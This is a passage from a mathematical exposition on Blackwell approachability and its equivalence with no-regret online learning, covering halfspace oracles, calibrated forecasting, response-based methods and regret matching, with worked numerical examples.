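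Farina mainly studies forecasts. Some no-regret algorithms accept a forecast vₜ of the next cost vector, and the same conversion gives a bound with ‖uₜ − vₜ‖ in place of ‖uₜ‖. Blackwell's strategy does not use forecasts. Good forecasts bring the player much closer to the target, and even if they are all wrong, the bound grows by at most a factor of 2, provided ‖vₜ‖ ≤ R.

### The diagonal game by gradient descent

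In the diagonal game the payoff is (x,y) and the target is the set of points (z,z) with 0 ≤ z ≤ 1. The lifted cone C consists of the points (a,b,b) with 0 ≤ b ≤ a. As before, the opponent plays 0.6 in every round and the player opens with 1.

Suppose the no-regret algorithm is lazy gradient descent, which multiplies the sum of the cost vectors so far by −η, for some step size η > 0, and projects the result onto the decision set K. The costs are minus the lifted payoffs, so the vector it projects is η times the sum of the lifted payoffs. Projecting a vector onto K means subtracting its closest point in C, which gives the projection onto C°, and then shrinking the remainder to length 1 if it is longer.

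After round 1 the sum is (1, 1, 0.6). The closest point of C is (1, 0.8, 0.8), and subtracting it from the sum gives (0, 0.2, −0.2). The oracle must return an x with 0.2x − 0.2y ≤ 0 for every y between 0 and 1, and only x = 0 satisfies this. The next rounds go as follows.

| Round | Player's move | Sum of lifted payoffs | Closest point of C | Remainder | Oracle's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
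| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 0.6) | (1, 0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0.2, −0.2) | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | (2, 1, 1.2) | (2, 1.1, 1.1) | (0, −0.1, 0.1) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (3, 2, 1.8) | (3, 1.9, 1.9) | (0, 0.1, −0.1) | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | (4, 2, 2.4) | (4, 2.2, 2.2) | (0, −0.2, 0.2) | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | (5, 3, 3) | (5, 3, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | any |

These are the same moves that Blackwell's projection strategy made, because after t rounds the remainder is t times Blackwell's direction, with a zero added as the first coordinate.

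We can check the regret bound on this run. With η = 1, the directions in rounds 1 to 4 have losses of 0, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.06, which total 0.22. The best fixed direction would have had a total loss of −0.283. The regret is therefore 0.503, or 0.126 per round, while the actual distance from S is 0.071. The difference is the total loss of 0.22, divided by the four rounds, which the proof adds to the right-hand side.

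η affects the length of θ but not its direction, and the oracle's answer depends only on the direction, so the player makes the same moves for every η. With η = 0.1 the regret per round falls to 0.076, although the game is unchanged. Any bound that holds for the best step size also holds for every other, so the player doesn't need to tune η.

Gradient descent on a lifted target does not always reproduce Blackwell's strategy. Suppose the target is the single point (1, 0) and the average payoff is (2, 1). Blackwell's strategy uses the direction from the target to the average, which is (1, 1). The lifted average is (1, 2, 1), the closest point of the cone is (1.5, 1.5, 0), and the remainder is (−0.5, 0.5, 1). This remainder corresponds to the halfspace 0.5z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0.5, which also touches the target but has normal direction (0.5, 1). Steering by either direction makes the average payoff converge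 to the target.

### From approachability to no-regret

For the opposite conversion, start with an online linear optimisation problem with a bounded, closed and convex decision set K and bounded cost vectors f. The player needs a vector-payoff game in which approaching the target means having no regret. Abernethy and colleagues let the player choose x from K, let the opponent choose f, and define the payoff as

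u(x,f) = (⟨f,x⟩, −f).

The first coordinate of the payoff vector is the player's loss, and the others are the negated loss vector. The target S is the polar of the cone that the lifted decision set generates.

By the definition of the polar, a vector (a,−g) is in S exactly when its inner product with (1,x′) is at most 0 for every x′ in K, that is, when a ≤ ⟨g,x′⟩ for every such x′. After T rounds, the average payoff is (a,−g), where a is the player's average cost and g is the average cost vector. It is therefore in S exactly when the player's average cost is no more than that of any fixed x′ in K, which means the player has no regret.

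The response condition holds because a player who knows f can choose the x in K with the lowest cost ⟨f,x⟩, so S is approachable by Blackwell's theorem. The halfspace oracle is trivial in this game, as Lee and colleagues explain. The relevant directions are those in the polar of S, which is the cone generated by the lifted K, so every non-zero direction has the form c(1,x) with c > 0 and x in K. If the player plays that x, the inner product of the direction with the payoff is c(⟨f,x⟩ − ⟨f,x⟩) = 0 for every f, the largest value the halfspace condition allows.

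For the bound, let x* be the best fixed choice in hindsight and let ū be the average payoff. The inner product of (1,x*) with ū is the player's average cost minus the average cost of x*, which is Regret/T. The distance formula takes a maximum over directions of length at most 1 in the polar of S, and (1,x*) divided by its length is one of them. So

dist(ū,S) ≥ (Regret/T) / ‖(1,x*)‖.

The length of (1,x*) is at most 1 + ‖K‖, where ‖K‖ is the length of the longest vector in K. If the regret is positive, it follows that

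Regret/T ≤ (1 + ‖K‖) × dist(ū,S),

and if the regret is zero or negative there is nothing to prove.

In the example from the first section, there are two actions, A and B, the losses are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and K is the set of mixes of A and B. The player starts with an even mix and then follows Blackwell's projection strategy in the new game. After round 1 the payoff is (0.5, −1, 0), and subtracting its projection onto S leaves 0.25 × (1, 0, 1). This gives the mix (0,1), so the player plays B in round 2 and has a loss of 1. The payoffs now add up to (1.5, −1, −1), the remainder is (1/3, 1/6, 1/6), and the player goes back to an even mix. The total loss is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, and always playing B would have given a loss of 1, so the regret is 1. Splitting evenly throughout would have done better, with a regret of 0.5.

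Splitting evenly can lose half a unit per round for ever, but Blackwell's bound D/√T applies to the converted strategy. With losses between 0 and 1, the largest distance D between two payoffs is √3. Since ‖K‖ = 1, regret per round is at most 2√3/√T against any sequence of losses, or about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds.

Blackwell's observation in the 1950s covered only games with a finite list of actions. The construction here adds one coordinate to the cost vector and works for any bounded convex K, including a ball, which has infinitely many extreme points. Lee and colleagues show that no general conversion can avoid the added coordinate. In one dimension, a player can bring the average payoff to its target at the rate 1/T by always pushing back against the accumulated error. But in one-dimensional online linear optimisation, an adversary can force a regret per round of order 1/√T. A general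 conversion that kept the dimension the same would contradict this lower bound.

### What "equivalent" means, and where the oracle comes in

Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2011) call the two problems equivalent "in a very strong sense" in the published version of *Blackwell Approachability and No-Regret Learning are Equivalent*. The equivalence is algorithmic, in that an algorithm for either problem can be used to build one for the other without looking inside it. In each round, the new algorithm calls the old one once and does some elementary work. If the regret is of order √T, the distance is of order 1/√T, and vice versa.

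Approachability and online linear optimisation remain different goals, and each conversion produces a new problem with its own decision set or target. Lee and colleagues' work on gradient equilibrium gives an example of how much equivalent goals can differ. A sequence of decisions can drive the average gradient of the losses to zero and still have large regret, or have vanishing regret and an average gradient that stays away from zero. Yet an algorithm for either of these two goals can be used to build one for the other. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that the conversion between approachability and online linear optimisation does not always preserve the best possible rates.

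The two reductions differ in what they assume about the halfspace oracle. In the game built from an online linear optimisation problem, the player computes the oracle's answer by dividing the direction c(1,x) by its first coordinate to get x. When a no-regret algorithm is used to solve an approachability problem, the oracle must be supplied as an input. The algorithm receives payoff vectors and returns directions, without using X, Y or the function u, and the oracle turns each direction into a move. Everything specific to the game, including the fact that S is approachable, enters through the oracle.

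The theorem requires only that a safe action exist for every direction, which follows from the response condition by a minimax theorem. As the first section showed, the minimax theorem for a scalar game follows from the existence of no-regret algorithms. Blackwell's theorem for convex sets can therefore be proved using only regret minimisation and some convex geometry. In *Blackwell Approachability meets Regret Minimization in the Dual*, a talk from the year before publication, Abernethy (2010) described each result as proving a convex-dual version of the other.

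The conversions are efficient if each call to the oracle counts as a single step. But Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, consider players whose moves are solutions to hard combinatorial problems, such as round trips that visit every node of a network exactly once. With such moves, S may be approachable even though nobody knows an efficient way to compute the safe actions.

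The idea of taking directions from a regret minimiser partly predates 2010. Farina notes that Geoffrey Gordon's Lagrangian hedging, from 2005 and 2006, partially overlaps with the construction.

Gradient equilibrium gives another way to see why the conversion works. The proof above shows that no direction separates the average payoff from the target by much. Lee and colleagues' conversion from approachability to gradient equilibrium works directly with the distance from the average payoff to S. Their algorithm also picks directions and passes them to the oracle, but its guarantee gives a sequence of points in the target cone whose average approaches the average payoff. Since the cone is convex, that average is also in the cone, so the average payoff must be near the cone.

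Lee and colleagues chain the conversions from regret to approachability to gradient equilibrium, and obtain a new regret minimiser based on gradient descent with a step size of 1. Its regret per round has the optimal order, ‖K‖ times the largest cost length divided by √T, and the player doesn't need to know the length of the costs or the number of rounds in advance. Ordinary gradient descent needs this information, or an adaptive rule, to set its step size.

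### Approachability without lifting

Shimkin (2016), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, avoids the extra dimension and the factor that comes with it. In place of the polar cone he uses the support function of S,

h(θ) = the largest value of ⟨θ,s⟩ over s in S,

which is the lowest threshold at which a halfspace facing in direction θ still contains S. With it, the distance formula extends to every closed convex set:

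dist(z,S) = max over θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 of (⟨θ,z⟩ − h(θ)).

The halfspace condition becomes the statement that, for each θ, some action x satisfies ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩ ≤ h(θ) for every y.

The algorithm now chooses θₜ from the whole unit ball, and its cost in round t is

gₜ(θ) = h(θ) − ⟨θ,uₜ⟩,

where uₜ is the payoff. This cost is convex in θ but usually not linear, so the player needs an algorithm for online convex optimisation, the version of the problem in which the costs are convex functions. The proof has the same shape as before. The oracle makes gₜ(θₜ) at least 0 in every round. The best fixed θ has a total cost of −T × dist(ū,S), by the distance formula. So the regret is at least T times the distance, and

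dist(ū,S) ≤ Regret/T,

with no factor in front.

If S is a cone, h(θ) is 0 for θ in S° and infinite elsewhere. The algorithm then has to stay in the polar cone, where the costs are linear, and Shimkin's scheme becomes the one from 2011. For other sets, each lifted direction (−c,θ) in the 2011 scheme has its own threshold, which may be higher than necessary. Shimkin's scheme always uses the tightest threshold, but the player must be able to compute h.

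With gradient descent, the next direction is θₜ + ηₜ(uₜ − sₜ), shrunk to length 1 if it is longer, where sₜ is a point of S that reaches furthest in the direction θₜ. If M is the largest distance between any payoff and any point of S, the distance bound is 4√2·M/√T, about 5.7 times the M/√T from Blackwell's own argument. When the player draws moves at random and records the actual payoffs, Shimkin's bound gains a random term that is zero on average. The probability that this term exceeds ε after T rounds is at most 6ρ²/(ε²T), where ρ is the most that a change in the player's move can shift the payoff.

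Blackwell's strategy belongs to this family. The direction it uses, the unit vector that points from S to the average payoff, is the θ with the lowest total cost so far. Always choosing that θ is the rule called follow-the-leader, applied here to the costs gₜ.

The first section showed that follow-the-leader can have very large regret, and it can here too. Let the target be the number 0 and let the payoffs be −1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. The running total alternates between −1 and 1, so the leader's direction flips every round, and each time the next payoff is on the safe side and the direction incurs a loss of 2. Regret grows by about 2 per round. Yet the average payoff after T rounds is only 1/T away from the target, so the strategy works, though we could not infer this from its regret.

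Shimkin resolves this by adding a penalty to the total loss, equal to a slowly growing multiple of ‖θ‖². The penalty doesn't change the leader's direction, but it shortens the vector when the accumulated error is small. Since the oracle responds only to the direction, the player makes the same moves. In the example, the loss per round falls from 2 to order 1/√t, and the regret is of order √T. Regret bounds then give Blackwell's 1/√T rate, with a leading constant of 2M instead of M. The step size in the diagonal game was also irrelevant because the oracle responds only to the direction.

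The link to follow-the-leader also produced a new, faster rate for sets S with a smooth boundary, meaning one without corners and with limited curvature. For these sets, the direction from S to the average payoff changes little from one round to the next once many rounds have passed. Follow-the-leader therefore has regret of order log T, and Blackwell's strategy brings the average of the expected payoffs to S at the rate (log T)/T. This result does not apply to polygons or cones, and if the average is taken over the actual payoffs instead, the random variation is still of order 1/√T.

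### Payoffs that are functions

Abernethy and colleagues sketch a further generalisation in an appendix to the preprint. Each round's payoff is a function G that assigns a number G(θ) to each point θ. The target is a set of functions, and K is the set of points at which none of these functions is positive. Points in K replace halfspaces as the oracle's input. Given a θ in K, the oracle returns an action whose payoff function is at most 0 at θ, whatever the opponent does. The distance of a function from the target is its largest value on K, or 0 if that value is negative.

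The proof carries over almost unchanged. An online convex optimisation algorithm picks θₜ from K and receives the payoff function as a gain. The oracle ensures that the algorithm's gain is never positive, so the average gain of the best fixed θ is at most the regret per round. If positive, that average gain is the distance of the average function from the target. The sketch does not state conditions on K or the payoff functions, but the argument needs K to be convex and bounded and the functions to be concave, since these algorithms can only maximise concave gains.

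Linear functions recover the lifted version of the theorem, and the functions ⟨θ,u⟩ − h(θ) on the unit ball recover Shimkin's version. Abernethy and colleagues see no immediate way to extend Blackwell's geometric proof to this setting, while the argument from regret needs no projection.

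## The halfspace oracle and what it costs

The halfspace oracle has to turn the direction θ into a safe action, whether θ comes from projection or from a no-regret algorithm. In many games, this step takes most of the computation.

### Solving the scalar game

To find a safe action, the oracle solves the scalar game from the proof that the response and halfspace conditions agree,

min over x of (max over y of ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩),

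and returns an x that attains the minimum. If S is approachable, this x keeps ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩ at or below h(θ), the support function of S, whatever the opponent does. The computation uses θ and u but not S.

In a finite game this is a linear programme. Suppose the player has n moves and the opponent has k, and let A(i,j) = ⟨θ,u(i,j)⟩ be the number that results from moves i and j. The unknowns are the probabilities x₁, …, xₙ and a bound v:

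minimise v, subject to
x₁A(1,j) + … + xₙA(n,j) ≤ v for each j from 1 to k,
x₁ + … + xₙ = 1, and no xᵢ negative.

The constraints cover only the opponent's k pure moves. A mixed y gives a weighted average of the k left-hand sides, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so an x that satisfies the constraints is safe against every y.

The dual of this programme, a second linear programme with the same optimal value, gives the opponent's best mix y*. Every action of the player yields at least v against y*. If v exceeds h(θ), the player has no reply to y* that puts the payoff in S, so S is not approachable. Solving the two programmes therefore gives either a safe action or a proof that none exists.

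For example, take the regret game from the first section with two actions, A and B, one of which costs 1 and the other 0. For θ = (1,2) the scalar game is:

| | A costs 1 | B costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 2 | −2 |
| Player plays B | −1 | 1 |

Playing A with probability 1/3 makes both columns average 0, and any other mix leaves one column positive. The solution (1/3, 2/3) is θ divided by the sum of its entries. This works for any number of actions and any nonzero θ with no negative entries, so in regret games the oracle only performs a division.

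Without such a shortcut, the player solves one linear programme per round, though approximate solutions are enough. Garber and Massalha show that if the oracle overshoots the threshold by at most ε for directions of length at most 1, the bound on the distance from S becomes Regret/T + ε. A no-regret algorithm can find these solutions, by the argument that gave the minimax theorem in the first section. After N practice rounds against worst-case replies, the worst-case value of its average action is within order 1/√N of the best possible. The player can thus use regret minimisation both to choose θ and to find an action for that θ. Keeping ε at order 1/√T takes about T practice rounds for every real one, or T² in all.

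### Calibrated forecasting

Abernethy and colleagues applied their conversion to calibrated forecasting, where the oracle needs much less computation than a linear programme. A forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Calibration is a modest requirement in one respect, since a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated if it rains every second day.

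Suppose the forecaster may only use the values 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. Let nᵢ be the number of days with forecast i/m, and let ρᵢ be the fraction of those days on which it rained. The calibration error after T days is

(n₀/T) × |ρ₀ − 0| + (n₁/T) × |ρ₁ − 1/m| + … + (n_m/T) × |ρ_m − 1|,

so a forecast that the forecaster seldom uses hardly matters. If the true chance of rain is always halfway between two values on the grid, every forecast is off by at least 1/(2m). The goal is therefore to bring the error down to 1/(2m).

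An adversary who chooses the weather after seeing the forecast can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5, and the calibration error is also at least 0.5. To avoid this, the forecaster has to draw the forecast at random, and the adversary must choose the weather before seeing the draw, though it may know the distribution.

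This gives a vector-payoff game. The player picks a distribution w over the m + 1 possible forecasts, and the opponent picks a chance of rain y between 0 and 1. The payoff has one coordinate for each forecast, and coordinate i is

w(i) × (y − i/m).

On average over the random draws, coordinate i of the average payoff is (nᵢ/T)(ρᵢ − i/m). The absolute values of these coordinates add up to the calibration error. The target S is the set of vectors whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to at most 1/(2m).

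The response condition holds because a player who knows y can forecast the nearest grid value with certainty. Only one coordinate of the payoff is then non-zero, and its size is at most 1/(2m). By Blackwell's theorem S is approachable, so calibrated forecasting is possible against any weather. Dean Foster had already derived calibration from Blackwell's theorem in 1999, but he used the halfspace condition and had to construct a safe action for each halfspace.

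To turn this existence proof into an algorithm, Abernethy and colleagues measure distance by adding up absolute values, as the calibration error does. The best direction for a vector z then has entries +1 and −1 that match the signs of z, so the directions θ come from the cube of vectors with all entries between −1 and 1. For a vector z outside S,

dist(z,S) = (max over θ in the cube of ⟨θ,z⟩) − 1/(2m).

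The oracle must return a w such that ⟨θ,u(w,y)⟩ ≤ 1/(2m) for every y. As in the earlier conversions, the distance is then at most the regret per round, but here without lifting or an extra factor.

The entry θ(i) is positive when it has tended to rain more often than forecast on the days with forecast i/m, and negative when it has tended to rain less often.

1. If θ(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0. The inner product is θ(0) × y, which is never positive.
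2. Otherwise, if θ(m) ≥ 0, forecast 1. The inner product is θ(m) × (y − 1), which is never positive either.
3. Otherwise θ starts positive and ends negative, so there are neighbours with θ(i) > 0 and θ(i+1) ≤ 0. Find such a pair by binary search: look at the middle entry, keep the half whose ends still have opposite signs, and repeat.
4. Write a = θ(i) and b = −θ(i+1). Forecast i/m with probability b/(a + b) and (i + 1)/m with probability a/(a + b).

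In step 4 the inner product is

ab/(a + b) × [(y − i/m) − (y − (i+1)/m)] = ab/(a + b) × 1/m.

The chance of rain y cancels out. Since a and b are at most 1, ab/(a + b) is at most 1/2, and the inner product is at most 1/(2m), as required.

For example, let m = 10, θ(3) = 0.5 and θ(4) = −0.25. The oracle forecasts 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3. If it rains, the inner product is 0.5 × (1/3) × 0.7 − 0.25 × (2/3) × 0.6 = 0.017. If it stays dry, it is 0.5 × (1/3) × (−0.3) + 0.25 × (2/3) × 0.4 = 0.017 again, below the permitted 0.05. Rain worsens the record at 0.3 and improves the record at 0.4, dry weather does the reverse, and the probabilities balance the two effects.

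A general-purpose linear programme for this game would have m + 2 unknowns in every round, whereas the binary search reads about log₂ m entries, or ten for a grid of a thousand steps. Updating θ is also fast. The payoff has at most two non-zero entries, so gradient descent changes at most two entries of θ and clips them to the range from −1 to 1. (The printed pseudocode subtracts the payoff from θ, but the proof needs it added, since the losses are minus the payoffs.) The whole algorithm takes time of order log m per forecast. In 2011 it was the first efficient algorithm for calibration. According to Abernethy and colleagues, all earlier methods took time polynomial in m.

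The excess of the calibration error over 1/(2m) shrinks at a rate of order √(m/T). The regret of gradient descent is at most √T times the diameter of the cube, 2√(m + 1), times the length of the longest payoff, which is at most 1. For m = 10 and a million forecasts, the excess is therefore at most 0.007, plus an error of order √(m/T) from the random draws.

### Calibration rates since 2011

In later work, the forecaster chooses the grid, and the error is the total calibration error, which is T times the error defined above. A finer grid reduces rounding error but leaves fewer days for each forecast. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, describes this trade-off as an approachability error of order √(mT) plus a rounding error of T/m. The two are equal when m is about T^(1/3), which makes each about T^(2/3). With a million forecasts, the best grid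 has about a hundred steps and each error is about 10,000, or 0.01 per forecast.

Foster and Rakesh Vohra achieved a calibration error of order T^(2/3) in 1998, and nobody improved the exponent for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan and colleagues, 2024) did so by arranging for old errors to cancel. Suppose it has rained too often on the days with a forecast of 30%. If the chance of rain on a later day is 20%, forecasting 30% again reduces the accumulated surplus on average. Dagan and colleagues modelled the planning of these cancellations as a board game. One player points to empty cells in a row. For each cell, the other player erases any minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right, then fills it with a plus or a minus sign. Fewer signs left at the end mean less uncancelled error. A good strategy for placing the signs gives a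 calibration error of order T^(2/3 − c) for some constant c > 0, which Dagan and colleagues did not compute.

In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, Dai and Fishelson (2026) found a better strategy for the board game and proved a bound of order T^0.662942288, the first with an explicit exponent below 2/3. The exponent is only about 0.0037 lower, which reduces the bound by about 5% for a million forecasts, constants aside. The proof first assumes that the forecaster can see the chance of rain, then removes this assumption with a minimax theorem, so it shows that a good forecaster exists but doesn't provide an efficient one.

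Zhang gave an efficient forecaster for the 2024 bound. It runs Dagan and colleagues' procedure on estimates of the chance of rain, and controls the error in those estimates with a correction similar to Blackwell's strategy. For T forecasts, the total running time is of order T^(7/2) log T. A million forecasts would take more than 10²¹ steps, compared with roughly ten million for the 2011 algorithm, which is therefore still the practical choice.

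The best possible exponent is unknown, but it lies between 0.544 and 0.663. Independent coin flips force an error of order √T on every forecaster. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to T^0.54389.

Two related measures do have settled rates. Smooth calibration error tests the forecasts only with weights that vary gradually from one forecast value to the next, so a small shift in the forecasts changes it only slightly. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that √T is the right order by constructing an adversary that punishes any attempt to make up for past errors. Multicalibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because the forecasts must be calibrated within each of several groups of cases. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the optimal rate for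 multicalibration is T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, if group membership may depend on the forecast. Three disjoint groups are enough to force this error.

### More outcomes and several targets

The binary search works because there are only two outcomes, so the forecasts lie on a line and the entries of θ must change sign somewhere along it. With three or more outcomes, the forecasts fill a triangle or a higher-dimensional shape, and the oracle needs another method.

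In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) return to linear programming for this case. Their forecasts must be calibrated and pass a second family of statistical tests, so that people with different losses can all act on the same forecast. Each requirement has its own payoff function and target set, and one sequence of forecasts must approach both sets.

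A player who can approach each set separately may not be able to approach them all at once. For example, if the payoff in both games is the player's move x and the targets are 0 and 1, the player can reach either target but not both. Hu and colleagues therefore require a stronger oracle. It receives one halfspace around each target and a set of weights, and it must return a single action for which the weighted average of the halfspace violations is never positive. When all the payoffs are linear in the difference between forecast and outcome, the minimax theorem guarantees that such an action exists, and a linear programme finds it.

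To reach accuracy ε with k outcomes, the method needs about k × (1/ε)^(k+1) observations, which grows exponentially in k. Hu and colleagues cite a lower bound which implies that methods that go through calibration in this way cannot avoid exponential growth.

### When the scalar game is too hard to solve

Other games have a huge number of pure moves. Suppose the player's moves are vertex covers, which are sets of nodes that touch every link in a network, and the opponent's moves are cuts, which divide the nodes into two groups. The linear programme then has a variable for every cover and a constraint for every cut. Finding a minimum-weight cover and a largest cut are both NP-hard, so an efficient exact oracle is unlikely.

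Both problems have efficient approximation algorithms. Given non-negative costs, an approximation algorithm with ratio α returns a legal move whose cost is at most α times the minimum. The standard ratio for vertex covers is 2. Garber and Massalha ask what a player can guarantee with such an algorithm instead of an exact one. In their setting, payoffs are losses with non-negative coordinates.

A player with only this access cannot always approach S, or even the scaled set αS. In their counterexample, the player picks x between 1 and α, the opponent's only move is 1, the loss vector is (x,1), and the target S is the single point (1,1). An approximation algorithm that always returns α satisfies the definition. The player's loss is then always (α,1), which is neither the target (1,1) nor the scaled target (α,α).

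But (α,1) is no worse than (α,α) in either coordinate. Garber and Massalha therefore assume that a lower loss is never worse for the player, and they add to αS every vector that is at most as large, coordinate by coordinate, as some point of αS. They prove that the player can approach this enlarged set at the usual rate of 1/√T whenever S is approachable.

The vector θ can have negative entries, which an approximation algorithm for non-negative costs cannot handle. The new oracle gets around this by returning two points.

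1. It replaces the negative costs with zeros and calls the approximation algorithm, which returns a legal move s.
2. It adds to s a vector with no negative entries, which points along the coordinates with negative costs. This vector is long enough that the resulting point x costs no more than the best point of the scaled action set. The point x may not be a legal move.

To handle an unknown y, the oracle repeats this against a no-regret algorithm that plays for the opponent, and averages the results. The player plays the averaged s, while the algorithm that picks directions receives the loss of the averaged x. The losses of the x points approach αS. Since s is at most x in every coordinate and losses grow with the player's move, the player's losses are no higher than those of the x points.

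Each round takes about T practice rounds, so the player makes on the order of T² calls to the approximation algorithm, or about a million when T = 1,000. If the opponent's moves are the ones that are hard to optimise over, and the approximation algorithm finds at least a fraction β of the maximum, the scaling factor is 1/β. If both players' moves are hard to optimise over, the factor is α/β and the calls for the player's side rise to order T³. With covers (α = 2) and cuts (β ≈ 0.878), the player's losses are at most about 2.3 times those of some point in S.

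The enlarged set suits problems in which every coordinate is a loss to keep small. It is useless for the diagonal game because it contains every possible payoff, so any strategy approaches it. It also does not suit calibration, where payoffs can be negative and errors in either direction count against the forecaster.

### Working from responses instead of halfspaces

Sometimes the scalar game is easy to solve, but projecting onto S or computing its polar cone or support function is hard. Finding a good reply to a known y can be much easier.

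The player can exploit this by making calibrated forecasts of the opponent's mix and playing the reply to each one. On the rounds with forecast q, the opponent's average mix is close to q and the player always gives the same reply, so the average payoff over those rounds is close to S. Vianney Perchet built an approachability algorithm on this idea in 2009. But calibration becomes computationally hard when the opponent has many moves.

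*Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) avoids forecasting. The player keeps two running averages, the average payoff aₜ and the average bₜ of target points in S. The first move and the first target point are arbitrary. After that, each round has three steps.

1. Let θ = aₜ − bₜ, and solve the scalar game with payoff ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩ for both sides. This gives a minimax action x for the player and a worst-case mix y* for the opponent.
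2. Play x.
3. Look up the response x* to y*, and add s = u(x*,y*), which is in S, to the list of target points.

Let v be the value of the scalar game. Because x is a minimax action, ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩ ≤ v for every y the opponent can play. Because y* is the opponent's best mix, every action, including x*, has a scalar payoff of at least v against it, so ⟨θ,s⟩ ≥ v. Together these give ⟨θ, u(x,y) − s⟩ ≤ 0. This is the inequality used in Blackwell's recursion, with s in place of the projection. The distance between aₜ and bₜ therefore shrinks at the rate D/√t, where D is the largest distance between two payoffs. Since S is convex, bₜ is in S, so the average payoff approaches S with the same bound as in Blackwell's theorem.

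In the diagonal game, suppose again that the opponent always plays 0.6 and the player opens with 1, and let the first target point be (0.5, 0.5). Then θ = (1, 0.6) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.1). The player's safe action is 0, and the worst case for the player is y* = 1. The player's response to 1 is 1, so the second target point is (1, 1). The average payoff is then (0.5, 0.6) and the average target point is (0.75, 0.75), so θ = (−0.25, −0.15). The player plays 1, the worst case is y* = 0, and the third target point is (0, 0). Over the first five rounds the player's moves are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the same as with Blackwell's projection. The opponent never plays 0 or 1, but the proof does not require y* to resemble what the opponent plays.

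The method still has to solve the scalar game in every round, and it uses both players' strategies from the solution, but it no longer needs a description of S. The player can even define S as the smallest convex set that contains the payoff of each response. Bernstein and Shimkin apply this to regret with side constraints, where the player must also keep a second average, such as spending, within a limit. In that problem, the response is just the best permitted reply to a known y, while projecting onto the target can be complicated.

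*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to give a better algorithm for linear swap regret, which compares the player's total loss with what it would have been if one fixed affine map had altered every choice. The payoff is the table of all products of a coordinate of the loss f with a coordinate of the choice x, together with f itself. The target is the smallest convex set that contains the payoffs in which x is the best reply to f. Computing the response only requires finding the x with the lowest loss ⟨f,x⟩, whereas earlier approaches had to work with the set of all affine maps that send the decision set into itself, which is intractable to optimise over in general.

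For a decision set in d dimensions, the new algorithm has linear swap regret of order d√T. The only previous efficient algorithm for general convex sets had a bound of order d⁴√T, which is a thousand times larger for d = 10, ignoring constants. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the order d√T on every decision set once T is at least of order d⁴. They show that approximate solutions of the scalar game are enough, so a no-regret algorithm can be used to solve it.

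To get the bound, the player must change coordinates before play begins, using the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the convex hull of the decision set and its mirror image. This ellipsoid can be found efficiently when the decision set is a polytope with an explicit description. When the player can access the set only through an optimisation routine, Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether an efficient preparation step can give the same regret bound.

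## Potential functions and the choice of direction

The halfspace oracle accepts any direction θ, so the player must choose one. Blackwell's projection strategy uses θ = a − p, where a is the average payoff and p is the point of S closest to a. This vector is the gradient of half the squared distance from a to S. Many other functions grow as the average payoff moves away from S, and the gradient of any sufficiently smooth one can replace a − p. A function used in this way is called a potential function.

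### A regret bound from a smooth potential

Take the regret game from the first section, now with n actions and costs between 0 and 1. Let uₜ be the payoff in round t, and let Rₜ = u₁ + … + uₜ be the cumulative regret vector. The regret is the largest entry of R_T, and the target S is again the set of vectors with no positive entry.

Let Φ be a smooth function of R. After round t the player sets θ = ∇Φ(Rₜ) and asks the oracle for an action with ⟨θ,u(x,f)⟩ ≤ 0 for every cost vector f. A second-order expansion gives

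Φ(Rₜ₊₁) = Φ(Rₜ) + ⟨∇Φ(Rₜ), uₜ₊₁⟩ + ½⟨uₜ₊₁, H uₜ₊₁⟩,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Φ at some point between Rₜ and Rₜ₊₁. The oracle makes the middle term zero or negative, so only the curvature of Φ can raise the potential. If the last term is never more than B, then

Φ(R_T) ≤ Φ(0) + B·T.

This bounds the regret if Φ is large whenever some entry of R is large. The general theorem is in Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's 2006 textbook. *OneNet* (2023), a paper on time-series forecasting, restates it to analyse ways of combining forecasters. *PDE approach to the problem of online prediction with expert advice* (2017) constructs potentials from functions of time and regret that satisfy a partial differential inequality.

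### Regret matching

Let Φ(R) be the sum of the squares of the positive entries of R. Its gradient is 2[R]₊, where [R]₊ is R with the negative entries replaced by zeros. In the regret game, when θ is this gradient, the oracle divides θ by the sum of its entries, so the player picks each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. This rule is called regret matching. If no regret is positive, the player may choose any action.

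With regrets (4, 1, −2), the probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0). Suppose the next costs are (1, 0, 0.5). The player's expected cost is 0.8, so the payoff is (−0.2, 0.8, 0.3), and its inner product with (4, 1, 0) is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. The inner product is zero for any costs, because the player's expected cost times the sum of the positive regrets equals the sum of the costs weighted by those regrets. The new regrets are (3.8, 1.8, −1.7), and the potential rises from 17 to 17.68.

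The second derivative of Φ jumps at zero, but a direct calculation replaces the expansion:

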